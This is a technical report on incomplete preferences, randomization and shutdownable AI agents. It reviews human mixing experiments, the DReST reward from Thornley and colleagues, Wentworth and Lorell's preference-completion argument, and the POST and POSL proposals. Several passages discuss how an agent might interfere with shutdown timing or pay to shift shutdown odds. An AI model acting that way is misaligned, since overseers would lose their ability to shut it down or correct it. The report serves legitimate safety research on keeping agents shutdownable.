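| Menu | Preference gap | Indifference | Wants the lottery | Slightly prefers A, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | either | either | randomizes | A somewhat more often |
| Slightly improved A, or B | either | always improved A | randomizes, leaning to improved A | improved A more often |
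| A or L | either | either | always L | A somewhat more often |
| A, or L minus a small fee | either | always A | always L | A more often |

Slightly improving one option can distinguish a preference gap from indifference, but not from a preference for the mixture. Suppose an agent values a lottery at the average score of its prizes plus a mixing bonus of 0.4 × α × (1 − α), where α is the chance of A. If A and B score the same, the agent chooses even odds. If A improves by 0.1, the agent chooses a 62.5% chance of A, and it stops randomizing only when the improvement reaches 0.4. An observer who tried only small improvements would conclude that this agent has a preference gap.

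Offering L directly distinguishes a preference gap from a preference for the mixture. On every valuation, L's value is halfway between A's and B's. So if the agent's valuations disagree about which of A and B is better, they also disagree about whether L is better than either one. An agent with a gap between A and B can prefer L to some third option, such as C, but not to A or B. If an agent always takes L over A and over B, it prefers the mixture to either prize, which violates Independence. The cautious agent that ranks bets by their lowest expected utility is an example.

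Choices are harder to interpret when the coin toss carries a fee. With a fee of 0.1, a toss between law and music scores the same as C. A preference gap remains between this toss and the legal career, so an agent with no taste for lotteries may pay the fee. Paying once therefore rules out indifference, but only an agent that pays every time shows a preference for the toss. An agent that can toss its own coin for free may also refuse to pay for someone else's, however much it likes lotteries.

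### What people do when they can randomize

People often give different answers to the same question. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) asked participants to make the same choices between lotteries more than once. Adeney (2026) reports in *Motivating Mixtures* that 71% of participants changed an answer when the repeats came one after another, and 90% did when the repeats were further apart. Forgetting or a change of taste can't easily explain the 71%. Agranov and Ortoleva also offered coin flips for a fee, but a participant who paid for one could have had either a preference gap or a preference for the mixture.

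Cettolin and Riedl (2019) looked for incomplete preferences and a preference for randomization in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*. In Adeney's summary, about 16% of their participants behaved in a way that fits both. This is much lower than the share of people who change their answers, though the two figures come from different tasks.

Later experiments show that randomizing is common and fairly stable. When Agranov, Healy and Nielsen (2023) repeated questions back to back, 52% of participants always mixed and 17% never did. Feldman and Rehbeck (2022) compared repeated choices with menus that let people build their own mixture. About 94% of participants mixed at least sometimes, and those who mixed more on one task tended to mix more on the other.

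But some people mix even when one option is clearly better. Rehbeck and Stelnicki (2024) let people mix a larger and a smaller sum of money, and more than 70% of the mixtures gave the smaller sum some chance. Neither a preference gap nor a reasonable wish to hedge explains this, so an experimenter can't assume that a person who mixes has one or the other.

Adeney sorts the possible explanations into three groups: people want the mixture, they have an ordinary preference with noise, or they are uncertain what they prefer. Each group includes a well-known model that starts from a set of utility functions, like those of the agent with two views of law and music. In the first group, the cautious agent may want a coin toss. In the second, the agent draws one function at random on each occasion and follows it, so it picks law on some days and music on others. In the third, the agent has a preference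 only when all its functions agree. We therefore can't tell why someone randomizes just from knowing that she has several utility functions.

Adeney recruited 900 people online, 300 for each of three versions of an experiment, and dropped 224, mostly for failing comprehension questions. In the first part, participants saw 12 pairs of lotteries worth about $12 or $14 on average. In two versions, they used a slider to mix each pair in any proportion, in steps of 10%. In the other, they chose between the same two lotteries ten times, and the proportions of their answers defined the mixture. In the second part, participants had to choose between one of their own mixtures and one of the lotteries in it.

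Someone who built a mixture because she wanted it should now put all the weight on it, and Adeney also counted answers that put 90% on it. Someone with a noisy preference should favour the lottery she had given more weight before (70%, for example) over the mixture. The table covers people who mixed in the first part and answered in the second. An answer can count in both columns.

| Version | Put at least 90% on their own mixture | Consistent with a noisy preference |
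|---|---|---|
| Slider | 14.8% | 75.7% |
| Slider, with notice that their mixture would reappear | 23.7% | 75.7% |
| Ten repeated choices | 11.4% | 78.4% |
| Answering at random | 18.2% | 59.6% |

Adeney concludes that noise explains most mixing and a taste for mixtures explains little. The figures against a taste for mixtures are fairly convincing, although in the version with notice some people do choose their mixture when they know it is theirs. In the slider version without notice, the published figures imply that only about 12% put at least 90% on the mixture after an exactly even split, so most people who gave A half the weight did not seem to want the even lottery.

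Adeney's test makes the case for noise look stronger than it is, because any answer given after an even split counts as consistent with noise. In the slider version, such answers make up about 40% of the consistent ones. Without them, about 65% of answers lean the expected way, compared with 55% by chance.

The experiment provides even less evidence about gaps. Participants could skip a question and receive an undisclosed mixture instead, and Adeney treats skipping as a sign of preference uncertainty. He reasons that someone who can't compare two lotteries probably can't compare one of them with a mixture of the two either. But only 24% of those who skipped a question also skipped the related one later, compared with 6% of those who had answered it. Adeney takes this as evidence that uncertainty matters little, but notes that skipping probably understates it. A person with a gap can still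 answer, since picking something is no harder for her than skipping.

The experiment also lacks a clean test of small improvements. An extra dollar of expected value raised a lottery's weight by about 12 percentage points on average. Indifference would produce a jump, but noise, preference gaps and a taste for mixing could all produce a gradual shift.

### Lack of preference as random choice

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would deterministically choose X when offered the two, and lacks a preference if and only if it would choose between them stochastically. They say this fits how we describe people, since we tend to think that someone who chooses X 60% of the time has no preference. Adeney would conclude that she prefers X, the option she chooses most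 often, and would give it to her.

The definition is useful for predicting what artificial agents will do, which is its purpose, and it avoids claims about what an agent feels or judges. But it has some odd results. An agent that has a preference gap but always takes the first option listed counts as having a preference. A language model that gives A a probability of 0.58 counts as lacking a preference at temperature 1 and as preferring A at temperature 0, even though the model is the same.

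On this definition, an agent that chooses randomly between A and B may still have a taste for the lottery L between them. Such an agent lacks a preference between A and B but prefers L to each, because it would deterministically choose L over either one. Those further choices would reveal its taste for mixing.

Thornley and colleagues want agents that satisfy POST, and so lack a preference between any two trajectories of different lengths, because they expect such agents to allow shutdown. In behavioural terms, these agents should choose randomly between lengths but reliably choose the better of two trajectories of the same length.

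### A reward for varying the length

To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues use a reward that falls when an agent keeps choosing the same length. They call it DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays a series of runs in the same small grid, where it collects coins. A run ends after a fixed number of steps unless the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. The reward for a coin of value c in run i is

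λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier runs in the series that had the length the agent has now chosen, and k is the number of possible lengths. If the agent had chosen every length equally often, N would equal (i − 1)/k and the first factor would be 1. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the long run three times and the short run once. Choosing the long run again multiplies its reward by 0.9, while choosing the short run multiplies it by about 1.11. Dividing by m, the most the agent could collect in a run of the chosen length, keeps longer runs from earning more reward just because they offer more coins.

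The agent observes only its position, which coins are left and whether the button is still there, so it can't tell which run it is in or what it did in earlier runs. Suppose a series has two runs, each with two possible lengths, and the agent always collects all the coins it can.

| Policy over two runs | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Always choose the same length | 1.949 |
| Choose each length with chance 1/2 | 2.001 |
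| Alternate | 2.054 |

Alternating would be best, but the agent can't tell which run it is in, so it must use the same chances in both. Even odds make a repeat least likely. Randomizing makes up for missing memory here, as it does in Icard's examples.

Thornley and colleagues state a theorem that, in any series of more than one run, every policy that maximizes this reward collects all available coins and chooses all lengths equally often. Even odds are best for two runs, but direct calculation shows that they aren't for some longer series. With 64 runs, two lengths and λ at 0.9, even odds earn an expected total of 66.9, while odds of 70 to 30 earn 67.6 because the agent gets a large bonus when it occasionally picks the neglected length. Always choosing the same length earns only 18.8, so the reward still strongly favours randomizing.

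In the main experiment, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button. There are coins worth 1, 2 and 3, and the best one available is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long run. Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with this reward and ten with a conventional reward for coins. Each agent trained for 2,048 series of 64 runs, using a simple learning method that stores a separate set of action probabilities for each situation.

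They used the entropy of each agent's choices to measure how evenly it chose between lengths. This score is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses two lengths equally often. They call it NEUTRALITY to distinguish it from Neutrality, the condition of never paying to shift probability between lengths. The figures are averages from the May 2026 version of the paper.

| Reward used in training | Entropy of run length | Share of available coins collected |
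|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| Varying-length | 0.995 | 0.900 |

An entropy of 0.995 corresponds to odds of about 54 to 46. The agents with the conventional reward almost always pressed the button. Those with the varying-length reward pressed it about half the time. They went for the coin worth 3 if they had pressed it and the coin worth 2 if they hadn't. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the others.

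"Available" in the last column means available in a run of the length the agent chose. An agent that picks a short run half the time is therefore not penalized on this measure, although it collects less in total. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that such agents keep randomizing no matter how many more coins the longer run offers. He regards this as a large loss in performance, because a longer run is often valuable for what the agent can do in it.

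Dividing by m makes the agents this insensitive. In another experiment, Thornley and colleagues left out the division and varied the value of one coin from 0.01 to 100 while keeping the coin for the other length at 1. The agents' odds then shifted towards the more valuable length. Entropy was above 0.5 for every value between 0.1 and 10, but an entropy of 0.5 corresponds to odds of about 89 to 11.

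### Gap or indifference in the trained agents

Thornley and colleagues use a version of the small-improvement test to argue that their reward produces preference gaps. In one grid, agents reliably chose a long run with a coin worth 2 over a long run with a coin worth 1, but chose randomly between the better long run and a short run with a coin worth 1. In another grid, they chose randomly between that short run and the worse long run. If the agents were indifferent in both random choices, they would have to be indifferent between the two long runs. Since they prefer one of them, at least one of the random choices must reflect a gap.

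The argument is valid, but it combines the choices of different agents. Thornley and colleagues trained a new agent for each grid, so no single agent showed the whole pattern. They expect an agent trained on several grids would show it, which seems likely because the reward favours the same choices in each grid.

Even a single agent that keeps randomizing after one option improves might not have a preference gap. An agent that wants the lottery itself can do the same, as the bonus for mixing showed. The test rules out indifference but not a taste for varying lengths.

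### Does the training create a taste for variety?

Over 64 runs, choosing between the two lengths at even odds earns a reward of 66.9, while choosing either length every time earns 18.8. No set of valuations could rank the mixture above both prizes. If an agent comes to want what earns more reward, it will want to vary its lengths and won't merely lack a preference between them.

This would matter if chance, rather than the agent, determined the length. Suppose a machine gives a long run 90% of the time, and the agent can pay some of its coins to make the odds even. An agent with a preference gap and no preference for mixing has no reason to pay. But if a developer used the varying-length reward here, over 64 runs with λ at 0.9, the agent would earn about 53.4 by leaving the odds alone and 66.9, before the fee, by making them even. Paying up to a fifth of its coins would therefore increase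 its reward, so the training would teach it to violate Neutrality.

Thornley and colleagues did not train agents in this setting. In their grids, every action has a deterministic result, so the agent's own choices are the only source of chance. They plan to train agents in deterministic grids and then test them in grids with random elements. Whether an agent trained this way would pay the machine depends on how it generalizes, which the reward alone doesn't determine.

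They don't answer the objection directly. Their closest argument is that an agent would be foolish to choose at random when free to choose, and then pay to change the odds when forced to randomize. They imagine an ice cream shop where a customer can pick a flavour or spin a wheel on Mondays. On Tuesdays she must spin the wheel, but she can bribe the server to bias it. They see no reason for her to pay on Tuesdays if she is content to spin on Mondays.

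A customer who wants even odds spins a fair wheel for free on Mondays. If Tuesday's wheel gives vanilla 90% of the time, she pays to make it fair. Her choices are consistent, but most customers don't share her preference for even odds.

Thornley and colleagues also prove that an agent that pays in such cases follows a dominated policy. Suppose the two days come up equally often and the only flavours are vanilla and chocolate. The customer could avoid paying the bribe by choosing chocolate 90% of the time on Mondays, and she would still get each flavour half the time overall. This argument persuades someone who cares about her overall share of each flavour, but not someone who wants even odds every day. The varying-length reward favours something closer to the second attitude. All the runs in a series take place in the same grid, so an agent earns nothing by balancing a long run in one grid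 with a short run in another.

Their other argument, from ordinary training, is more helpful. If an agent chooses at random between two identical cups of coffee, its user probably doesn't care which one it brings. Training would discourage the agent from bribing the barista to change the odds, because that would waste the user's money. So even if the varying-length reward pushes an agent towards a taste for variety, the rest of its training may discourage it from paying for variety.

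The agents in the original experiments can't be used to answer this question, because each is a table of action probabilities for one grid, with no entries for new lotteries. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of reward to train neural-network agents and fine-tune language models, both of which can respond to new situations. They found that these agents generalized to choosing randomly between lengths and pursuing their goals well within each length.

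The team's online post about this work, *Towards shutdownable agents*, describes a test in which language models could give something up to influence when shutdown occurs. In all four models, the varying-length reward lowered the share of answers that did so. The share was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than in models fine-tuned on a conventional reward, and 17 to 27 points lower when there was little to gain from influencing shutdown. This is some evidence against a strong taste for variety, since an agent with that taste would sometimes give something up to change the odds.

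A sharper test would vary the agent's starting odds. An agent that wants variety should pay to shift 90–10 odds towards even, but not to shift even odds towards 90–10. An agent with only a preference gap should pay for neither. Researchers could also show the agent its history. If its last ten runs were long, an agent that wants variety would choose a short one, while an agent with only a preference gap would have no reason to.

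Experimenters testing language models also have to allow for poor randomizing. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) presents evidence that leading models fail to sample from fairly simple distributions even when they know the right one. For example, models asked to write a multiple-choice question heavily favour C as the answer. So a model that picks the long run 80% of the time might prefer it or might just favour its label. Swapping the labels would help show which. The same models can convert random numbers supplied to them from one distribution to another, so an experimenter could also include a random number with each question and see whether the model uses it to even out its choices.

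## Does the ability to randomize give an agent reason to complete its preferences?

An agent with gaps can flip a coin to choose between options or to decide which preferences to adopt. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that such an agent can often do better by its own preferences if it fills in some of its gaps at random before trading. They conclude that agents with gaps will tend to complete their preferences. If so, gaps are unstable in any agent that can randomize and commit itself.

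Wentworth's earlier *Why Subagents?* (2019) modelled an agent with gaps as a committee whose members each have a utility function and can each veto a trade. A trader can't take such a committee through a series of trades that ends where it began and charge it for each one, so Wentworth saw nothing wrong with its preferences. He now thinks he overlooked the contracts that the members could make with each other.

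### The pizza contract

David and John share a pizza and rank the toppings differently.

| Utility for | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

John and David accept a trade only if both prefer the new pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they have a preference gap between anchovy and each of the other toppings. John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni. So they never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both would prefer to have pepperoni.

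Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract in which John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his veto on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair then has a complete ranking, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

Whether both gain depends on how often each trade comes up. Suppose they sign the contract before they know which pizza they will get. They are equally likely to get mushroom or anchovy, and they can make at most one trade. If they get mushroom, someone offers them anchovy half the time. If they get anchovy, someone always offers them pepperoni.

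| Policy | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David | John |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both vetoes | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2 | 1.5 |
| Drop only John's | 25% | 75% | 0% | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Drop only David's | 50% | 0% | 50% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Drop both | 25% | 25% | 50% | 2 | 2.25 |
| Drop John's, and David's with chance 1/2 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 2.25 | 1.75 |

David gains nothing if they drop both vetoes, because he loses anchovy too often. If anchovy were offered only 40% of the time, he would be worse off than before, at 1.9. They can solve this by randomizing the contract. If a coin toss decides whether David gives up his veto, both gain.

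Keeping both vetoes is therefore like C, the compromise that only a coin toss beats. No single policy would make both David and John better off than they are with both vetoes, but a lottery over policies would.

Both would benefit if David's veto were dropped with any probability strictly between 1/4 and 1. An even chance is special because it leaves the frequency of anchovy at 50%, so the only change is that a quarter of all outcomes move from mushroom to pepperoni. Anyone who prefers pepperoni to mushroom should count that as an improvement, however strongly they feel about anchovy.

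This makes the argument harder to reject than the argument for tossing a coin instead of taking C. It needs only Stochastic Dominance, which Francis and Gustafsson defend for agents with gaps, and not Independence. It's also consistent with Negative Dominance, because pepperoni is one of the new policy's prizes and mushroom is one of the old policy's.

But someone who accepts Caspar Hare's principle of Recognition can still resist it and keep both vetoes. If the contract changes the pair's pizza at all, it changes mushroom to anchovy or anchovy to pepperoni, and they don't prefer the new pizza in either case. So, as in Hare's puzzle about opaque sweetening, there is no state in which the contract gives them a pizza they prefer to the one they would have had.

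### The general claim and its limits

Wentworth and Lorell generalize from the pizza example to any agent that prefers one state to another and has no preference between some third state and either of them. They call such preferences "strongly incomplete". The small-improvement test detects this pattern, so in this report's terms the agent has a preference gap.

They randomly add two preferences, one for the third state over the worse one and one for the better state over the third. The first makes the third state more likely, and the second makes it less likely. They then adjust the probability of adding each preference until the third state is exactly as likely as before. With the pizzas, adding both preferences for certain makes anchovy too unlikely, so David's preference has to be added less often. On net, this always moves some probability from the worse state to the better one.

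If an agent has no gaps of this kind, its lack of preference behaves like indifference. One can then sort the states into groups within which the agent has no preferences, and numbering the groups in order of preference gives a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell therefore think an agent has an incentive to keep making such contracts until it maximizes utility.

They acknowledge that the argument assumes every trade it relies on has some chance of coming up. If nobody ever offers anchovy to someone with mushroom, John has nothing to give David in return for giving up his veto. One commenter gives the starker example of two people who would each have to risk dying for the other's sake. Death is irreversible, so no later trade could make up for it.

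The argument also assumes that David and John agree about how likely the offers are. Suppose David thinks that someone with mushroom gets an offer of anchovy only 10% of the time, while John thinks it's 50%. If John gives up his veto for certain, David will accept the contract only if the chance of giving up his own veto is below 20%. John will accept it only if that chance is above 25%, so no such contract suits both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people who disagree like this might bet with each other or buy insurance instead.

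Wentworth and Lorell's most important caveat is that their setup involves "inconsistent myopia". David and John ignore later trades when they judge each trade by the pizza it gives them, yet they think ahead when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell say this makes sense if a designer, or a process such as evolution or training, chooses the preferences of an agent that will later trade short-sightedly. Otherwise, David and John should value each pizza partly for what they can trade it for, and that value can change as time runs out or as they learn more. The contract would then have to fix a policy, not just a ranking of pizzas.

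### Thornley's reply

The argument matters to AI researchers because Elliott Thornley had proposed using preference gaps to keep artificial agents willing to shut down. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he had also argued that no theorem shows that agents who don't maximize expected utility are liable to choose dominated strategies. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, he replies that its conclusion depends on the veto rule.

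Suppose the pair has mushroom and knows that someone will offer anchovy and then pepperoni. Under the veto rule, they refuse the anchovy and keep the mushroom. But an agent that looks ahead can compare whole sequences of trades.

| Sequence | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Keep mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Trade for anchovy and stop | 3 | 1 |
| Trade for anchovy, then for pepperoni | 2 | 3 |

Thornley suggests the Caprice Rule. The agent rules out a sequence if another one scores at least as high on every utility function and higher on at least one, and it chooses arbitrarily among the rest. Here it rules out keeping the mushroom, because trading twice scores higher on both utility functions. It may end up with anchovy or pepperoni, and it has no preference between them. So it avoids the bad result without completing its preferences.

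Wentworth answers that real agents seldom know which trades they will get. Thornley replies that the agent can treat an uncertain sequence as a lottery. Suppose the pair has a 50% chance of getting an offer of pepperoni. Trading for anchovy and then accepting pepperoni if possible scores 2.5 for David and 2 for John, so the rule still excludes keeping the mushroom. If the chance is 25%, the plan scores only 1.5 for John, and the rule permits them to keep the mushroom.

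Another commenter objects to this last result because whoever trades for anchovy will end up with either pepperoni, which is better than mushroom, or anchovy, which is no worse than mushroom. But Thornley points out that the rule "never worse and sometimes better" is unsafe when preferences have gaps, because it can rank lotteries in a circle. The rule about people's lives that Tarsney and his co-authors discuss has the same problem.

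Thornley also argues that the agent has no reason to change its own preferences, whether or not it can foresee the trades. If it can, it can plan for them without new preferences, and if it can't, it won't realize that it has missed anything. The only remaining case is that a far-sighted designer completes the preferences of a short-sighted agent. He grants that this is possible but says that designers could also decide to leave the gaps in place.

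### Choosing well without completing preferences

Petersen (2023) turns this kind of reply into a set of theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Petersen calls an agent "invulnerable" if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences don't determine its choice.

Looking ahead isn't always enough to avoid a worse outcome. Suppose the pair has pepperoni and can trade it for anchovy, then trade the anchovy for mushroom. They have a preference gap between pepperoni and anchovy, so they may make the first trade. They also have a gap between anchovy and mushroom, so they may make the second if they forget about the pepperoni. They would then have mushroom, which is worse for both of them than pepperoni.

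Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, prevents this by taking earlier options into account. The agent picks a plan only if no plan available now or earlier dominates it. Once the pair has passed up pepperoni, the rule therefore forbids mushroom, and they keep the anchovy. The rule only restricts what the agent does when it has no preference, so it never requires the agent to act against its preferences.

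Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule is invulnerable when it knows what each choice will lead to, even if it plans afresh at every step. When there are chance events, the proof requires that their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. This condition isn't needed if the agent works backwards from its last decision. All these results assume that the agent has settled probabilities, so they cover preference gaps between careers but not between bets on an urn of unknown composition.

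One worry is that such a rule in effect completes the agent's preferences. After passing up pepperoni, the pair reliably keeps anchovy when offered mushroom, as if they preferred anchovy to mushroom. Petersen calls this "trammelling". In a comment, Wentworth objects that Petersen's rule only moves the trammelling to the start, because once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete.

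Petersen replies that the agent could have picked another plan, and that no single complete ranking fits everything it might do. Suppose one menu offers law, law with a raise, and music, and another offers law with a raise, music, and music with a raise. An agent with gaps between law and music may choose music from the first menu and law with a raise from the second. To fit both choices, a complete ranking would have to place music at least as high as law with a raise, and law with a raise at least as high as music with a raise. Music would then rank at least as high as music with a raise, which is in fact better.

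Wentworth is right that anyone who watches the agent carry out a single plan may be unable to tell it from a utility maximizer, but Petersen is also right that the agent has a wider range of permitted plans.

Petersen also considers options that the agent didn't foresee. If the agent can compare options within a class but not across classes, it always has at least as many options left to choose between as there are classes. This result applies to an agent that compares only trajectories of the same length. It doesn't apply to David and John, because their options don't form such classes. Both rank sausage above mushroom and anchovy, but as a pair they can't rank mushroom against anchovy.

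### Sticking to a policy

Foresight doesn't help in the example with the random starting pizza, because each pizza allows only one trade. If the pair decides only after seeing which pizza they have, they may keep it, whether it is mushroom or anchovy. Each decision belongs to some undominated policy, since they would keep the mushroom if they dropped only David's veto and the anchovy if they dropped only John's. But a pair that would keep either pizza is following the dominated policy of keeping both vetoes.

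To avoid this, they need to choose a policy before they see the pizza, and then follow it. Philosophers call this resolute choice, an idea due to Edward McClennen. A resolute agent carries out the plan that looked best at the start, even if another choice looks better later. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, interprets this as cooperation between an agent's successive selves, and proposes versions that avoid dominated strategies and remain practical to compute.

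People often object to resolute choice because it can require an agent to act against its current preferences. Thornley notes that an agent with preference gaps never has to do this, because it uses its earlier plan only to choose between options when it has no preference between them. An agent with cyclic preferences that avoids a money pump by being resolute must at some point choose an option it disprefers.

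This advantage is hard to see in the story of David and John. If John learns that they have mushroom, the contract lowers his expected utility from 2 to 1.5. He would want to withdraw, so David needs some way to hold him to it. A single agent with the same two utility functions has no preference between mushroom and anchovy, so it can follow its plan without enforcement, provided that it remembers the plan.

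The contract also avoids the money pump that Danan describes for agents that randomize whenever they have a gap. It only moves the pair from mushroom to anchovy and from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't return to an earlier option.

### The equivalence theorem for whole policies

Walley's theorem about menus that contain all their mixtures also applies when the options are policies. If an agent can randomize over policies and its set of valuations is closed and convex, then a policy is undominated exactly when some valuation in the set ranks it at least as high as every other policy. An expected utility maximizer could therefore have adopted any undominated policy that the agent adopts.

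To see how this works with the pizzas, let the agent leave open every weighted average of David's and John's utilities.

| Weight on David's utility | Ranking of the three pizzas | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy | drop only David's veto |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom | drop both |
| Above 2/3 | anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom | drop only John's veto |

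Keeping both vetoes is not the best policy at any weight. The randomized contract is among the best policies when the weight is exactly 2/3, because anchovy and pepperoni then score the same and it doesn't matter how often the agent trades one for the other.

Randomizing matters most when no single policy is better than the agent's policy on every valuation, but a mixture of policies is. For example, if anchovy is offered only 40% of the time, maximality lets an agent that can't randomize keep both vetoes, even though no valuation ranks that policy first. Maximality forbids that policy once the agent can randomize.

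So the ability to randomize gives the agent a reason to act as some completion of its preferences would recommend. But the theorem doesn't determine which completion, and it can change from one problem to the next. The agent might drop only David's veto on Monday, as if it gave David's utility little weight, and drop only John's on Tuesday. Each policy is undominated when considered alone.

But if the agent plans for both days together, its two policies average 2 for David and 1.875 for John. Dropping John's veto on both days, and David's with a chance of 3/4, would average 2.125 for David and 2 for John. The agent should therefore reject the mixed plan, and any undominated plan for both days is ranked first by a single valuation. Pettigrew and his co-authors found the same kind of coordination for picking strategies. The more of its future an agent plans at once, the more consistently it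 has to resolve its preference gaps, and if it chose one policy for its whole life, a single valuation would fit that entire policy.

This is the best case for Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion, but it still doesn't give the agent a reason to have complete preferences. The agent has no preference among dropping David's veto, dropping John's and dropping both, so it can pick any of the three. Two identical agents could pick differently without either making a mistake. The policy also covers only the choices the agent planned for. Suppose a stranger unexpectedly offers the agent pepperoni in exchange for its anchovy and a small fee. An agent that had completed its preferences with equal weights would pay, because pepperoni scores 2.5 and anchovy only 2. An agent that had only adopted a policy would still have a preference gap between the two, and so no reason to pay.

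The theorem's conditions matter. Suppose one agent has both utility functions and is also unsure of the chance that anchovy will be offered, which could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. As when David and John disagreed, no lottery over vetoes is better on every valuation, because none is better on both David's utilities at 10% and John's at 50%. Keeping both vetoes is therefore undominated even if the agent can randomize. Yet no combination of a weight and a chance ranks it first, since dropping John's veto is better whenever David's weight is above 1/3, and dropping David's is better whenever that weight is below 2/3.

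The theorem fails here, as it does with the bet on a silver prize, because the agent pairs every belief with every utility function. Nau shows in *The shape of incomplete preferences* that dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms instead gives a convex set of expected utilities, in which the value of a prize may depend on the state. Representing preferences only by pairs of probabilities and state-independent utilities requires a stronger axiom. An agent that accepts only such pairs can therefore have an undominated policy that no expected utility maximizer with one of its valuations would choose.

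Even if an agent has no reason to fill its preference gaps, it may also have no reason to keep them. Agents usually have reason to resist changes to their preferences, because the changes would lead them to make choices they currently disprefer. Thornley acknowledges that this doesn't obviously apply to gaps. If an agent with a gap between two options comes to prefer one of them, it will choose that option, which it didn't disprefer before the change. He suggests that developers might train an agent to value keeping its current pattern of preferences, but says he wouldn't want to rely on this.

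## What do mixtures change for an agent with no preference about when it is shut down?

An artificial agent that can achieve more by staying switched on has a reason to resist shutdown. Making it indifferent to when it is shut down wouldn't solve this, because it would still prefer a longer run that offered slightly more. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) therefore proposes training agents to have preference gaps between runs of different lengths. The January 2026 version starts from these gaps and argues in steps that the agent will allow shutdown. The July 2026 revision has the same starting point and conclusion.

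An agent that satisfies POST has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and none between trajectories of different lengths. For example, if such an agent wants paperclips, it prefers a long run with three paperclips to a long run with two. But it has no preference between either long run and a short run, whether the short run yields one paperclip or a million.

### Limited and unlimited gaps

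Most people's preference gaps are limited in size. Thornley has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and adding chocolate chips to the mint doesn't change that, but adding raisins would make him prefer the pistachio. Under POST, no improvement or worsening closes the gap. Thornley doesn't consider this difference a problem, because he sees no reason to think gaps have a maximum size.

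The size of the gaps matters once lotteries are available. Suppose shutdown can come early, late or in the middle, with the same scores as career A, career B and the compromise C respectively. The agent has a preference gap between any two of these times, but it prefers an even lottery between early and late shutdown, worth 0.5, to shutdown in the middle, worth 0.4. If the operators planned to shut it down in the middle, it would have a reason to interfere, even though it doesn't prefer either of the other times.

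Widening the gap stops the agent from preferring the lottery only if the early and late runs don't improve too much. Suppose the agent also leaves open every score for the middle run from 0.4 − k to 0.4 + k. It then has no preference between the lottery and the middle run if k is at least 0.1. But if the early and late runs both improve by 1, the lottery is worth 1.5 and k has to be at least 1.1. Only an unlimited gap prevents a preference for the lottery however large the improvement. Negative Dominance would also rule out that preference, but an agent that goes by unanimous valuations violates that principle here.

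### From trajectories to lotteries

POST covers only trajectories, but a real agent rarely knows how long it will run. Thornley calls two lotteries "same-length" if they give positive probability to exactly the same lengths, even if the probabilities differ. For example, a lottery with a 60% chance of length 1 and a 40% chance of length 2 is same-length with one that gives those lengths chances of 90% and 10%. It isn't same-length with a lottery that is certain to have length 1, or with a lottery over lengths 3 and 4.

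He extends POST to the condition that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries (POSL). If two lotteries have no length in common, POSL follows from POST and Negative Dominance, because the agent doesn't prefer any prize of either to any prize of the other.

A different argument is needed for lotteries that share some but not all run lengths. Suppose the agent prefers a sure $3 from a short run to a lottery that gives $2 from a short run with probability 2/3 and $5 from a long run otherwise. The sure option is probably better and never worse, which may make this preference seem reasonable, but the same reasoning leads to a cycle. In the table, the three states are equally likely.

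| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| 2 | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| 3 | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| 4 | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| 5 | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| 6 | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

Each prospect has a better trajectory than the next one in two of the three states, and a trajectory of a different length in the remaining state. Prospect 6 has the same advantage over prospect 1. So if an agent always prefers a prospect that is probably better and never worse than another, it prefers each prospect to the next, and prospect 6 to prospect 1.

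Thornley assumes that an agent with any preference between partly overlapping lotteries would also have preferences in clear cases like these. He calls this Non-Arbitrariness. Since competent agents don't have circular preferences, he concludes that they have no preference between any partly overlapping lotteries. A critic could reply that an agent might prefer prospect 1 to prospect 2 without accepting the general rule. But Thornley doesn't have to rely on this argument alone, because he thinks developers can also train agents to satisfy the extension directly.

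Under this extension, the agent never prefers a lottery over several lengths to a single trajectory, because the two aren't same-length. The agent can compare a lottery over trajectories of one length with a trajectory of that length, but if it maximizes expected utility within each length, the lottery is never better than the best trajectory in it. Adding every mixture to a menu of trajectories therefore leaves the best trajectories of each length permissible. Shutdown at the middle time stays permissible however good the early and late runs are.

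The same rule stops the agent from preferring a trajectory to a lottery over several lengths. Suppose it can choose either a short run with $3 or a lottery with a 99% chance of a short run with $2 and a 1% chance of a long run with $2. It has no preference between them, so it may take the lottery. This would be a serious defect in an agent that often faced such choices, which is one reason it matters what lotteries agents face in deployment.

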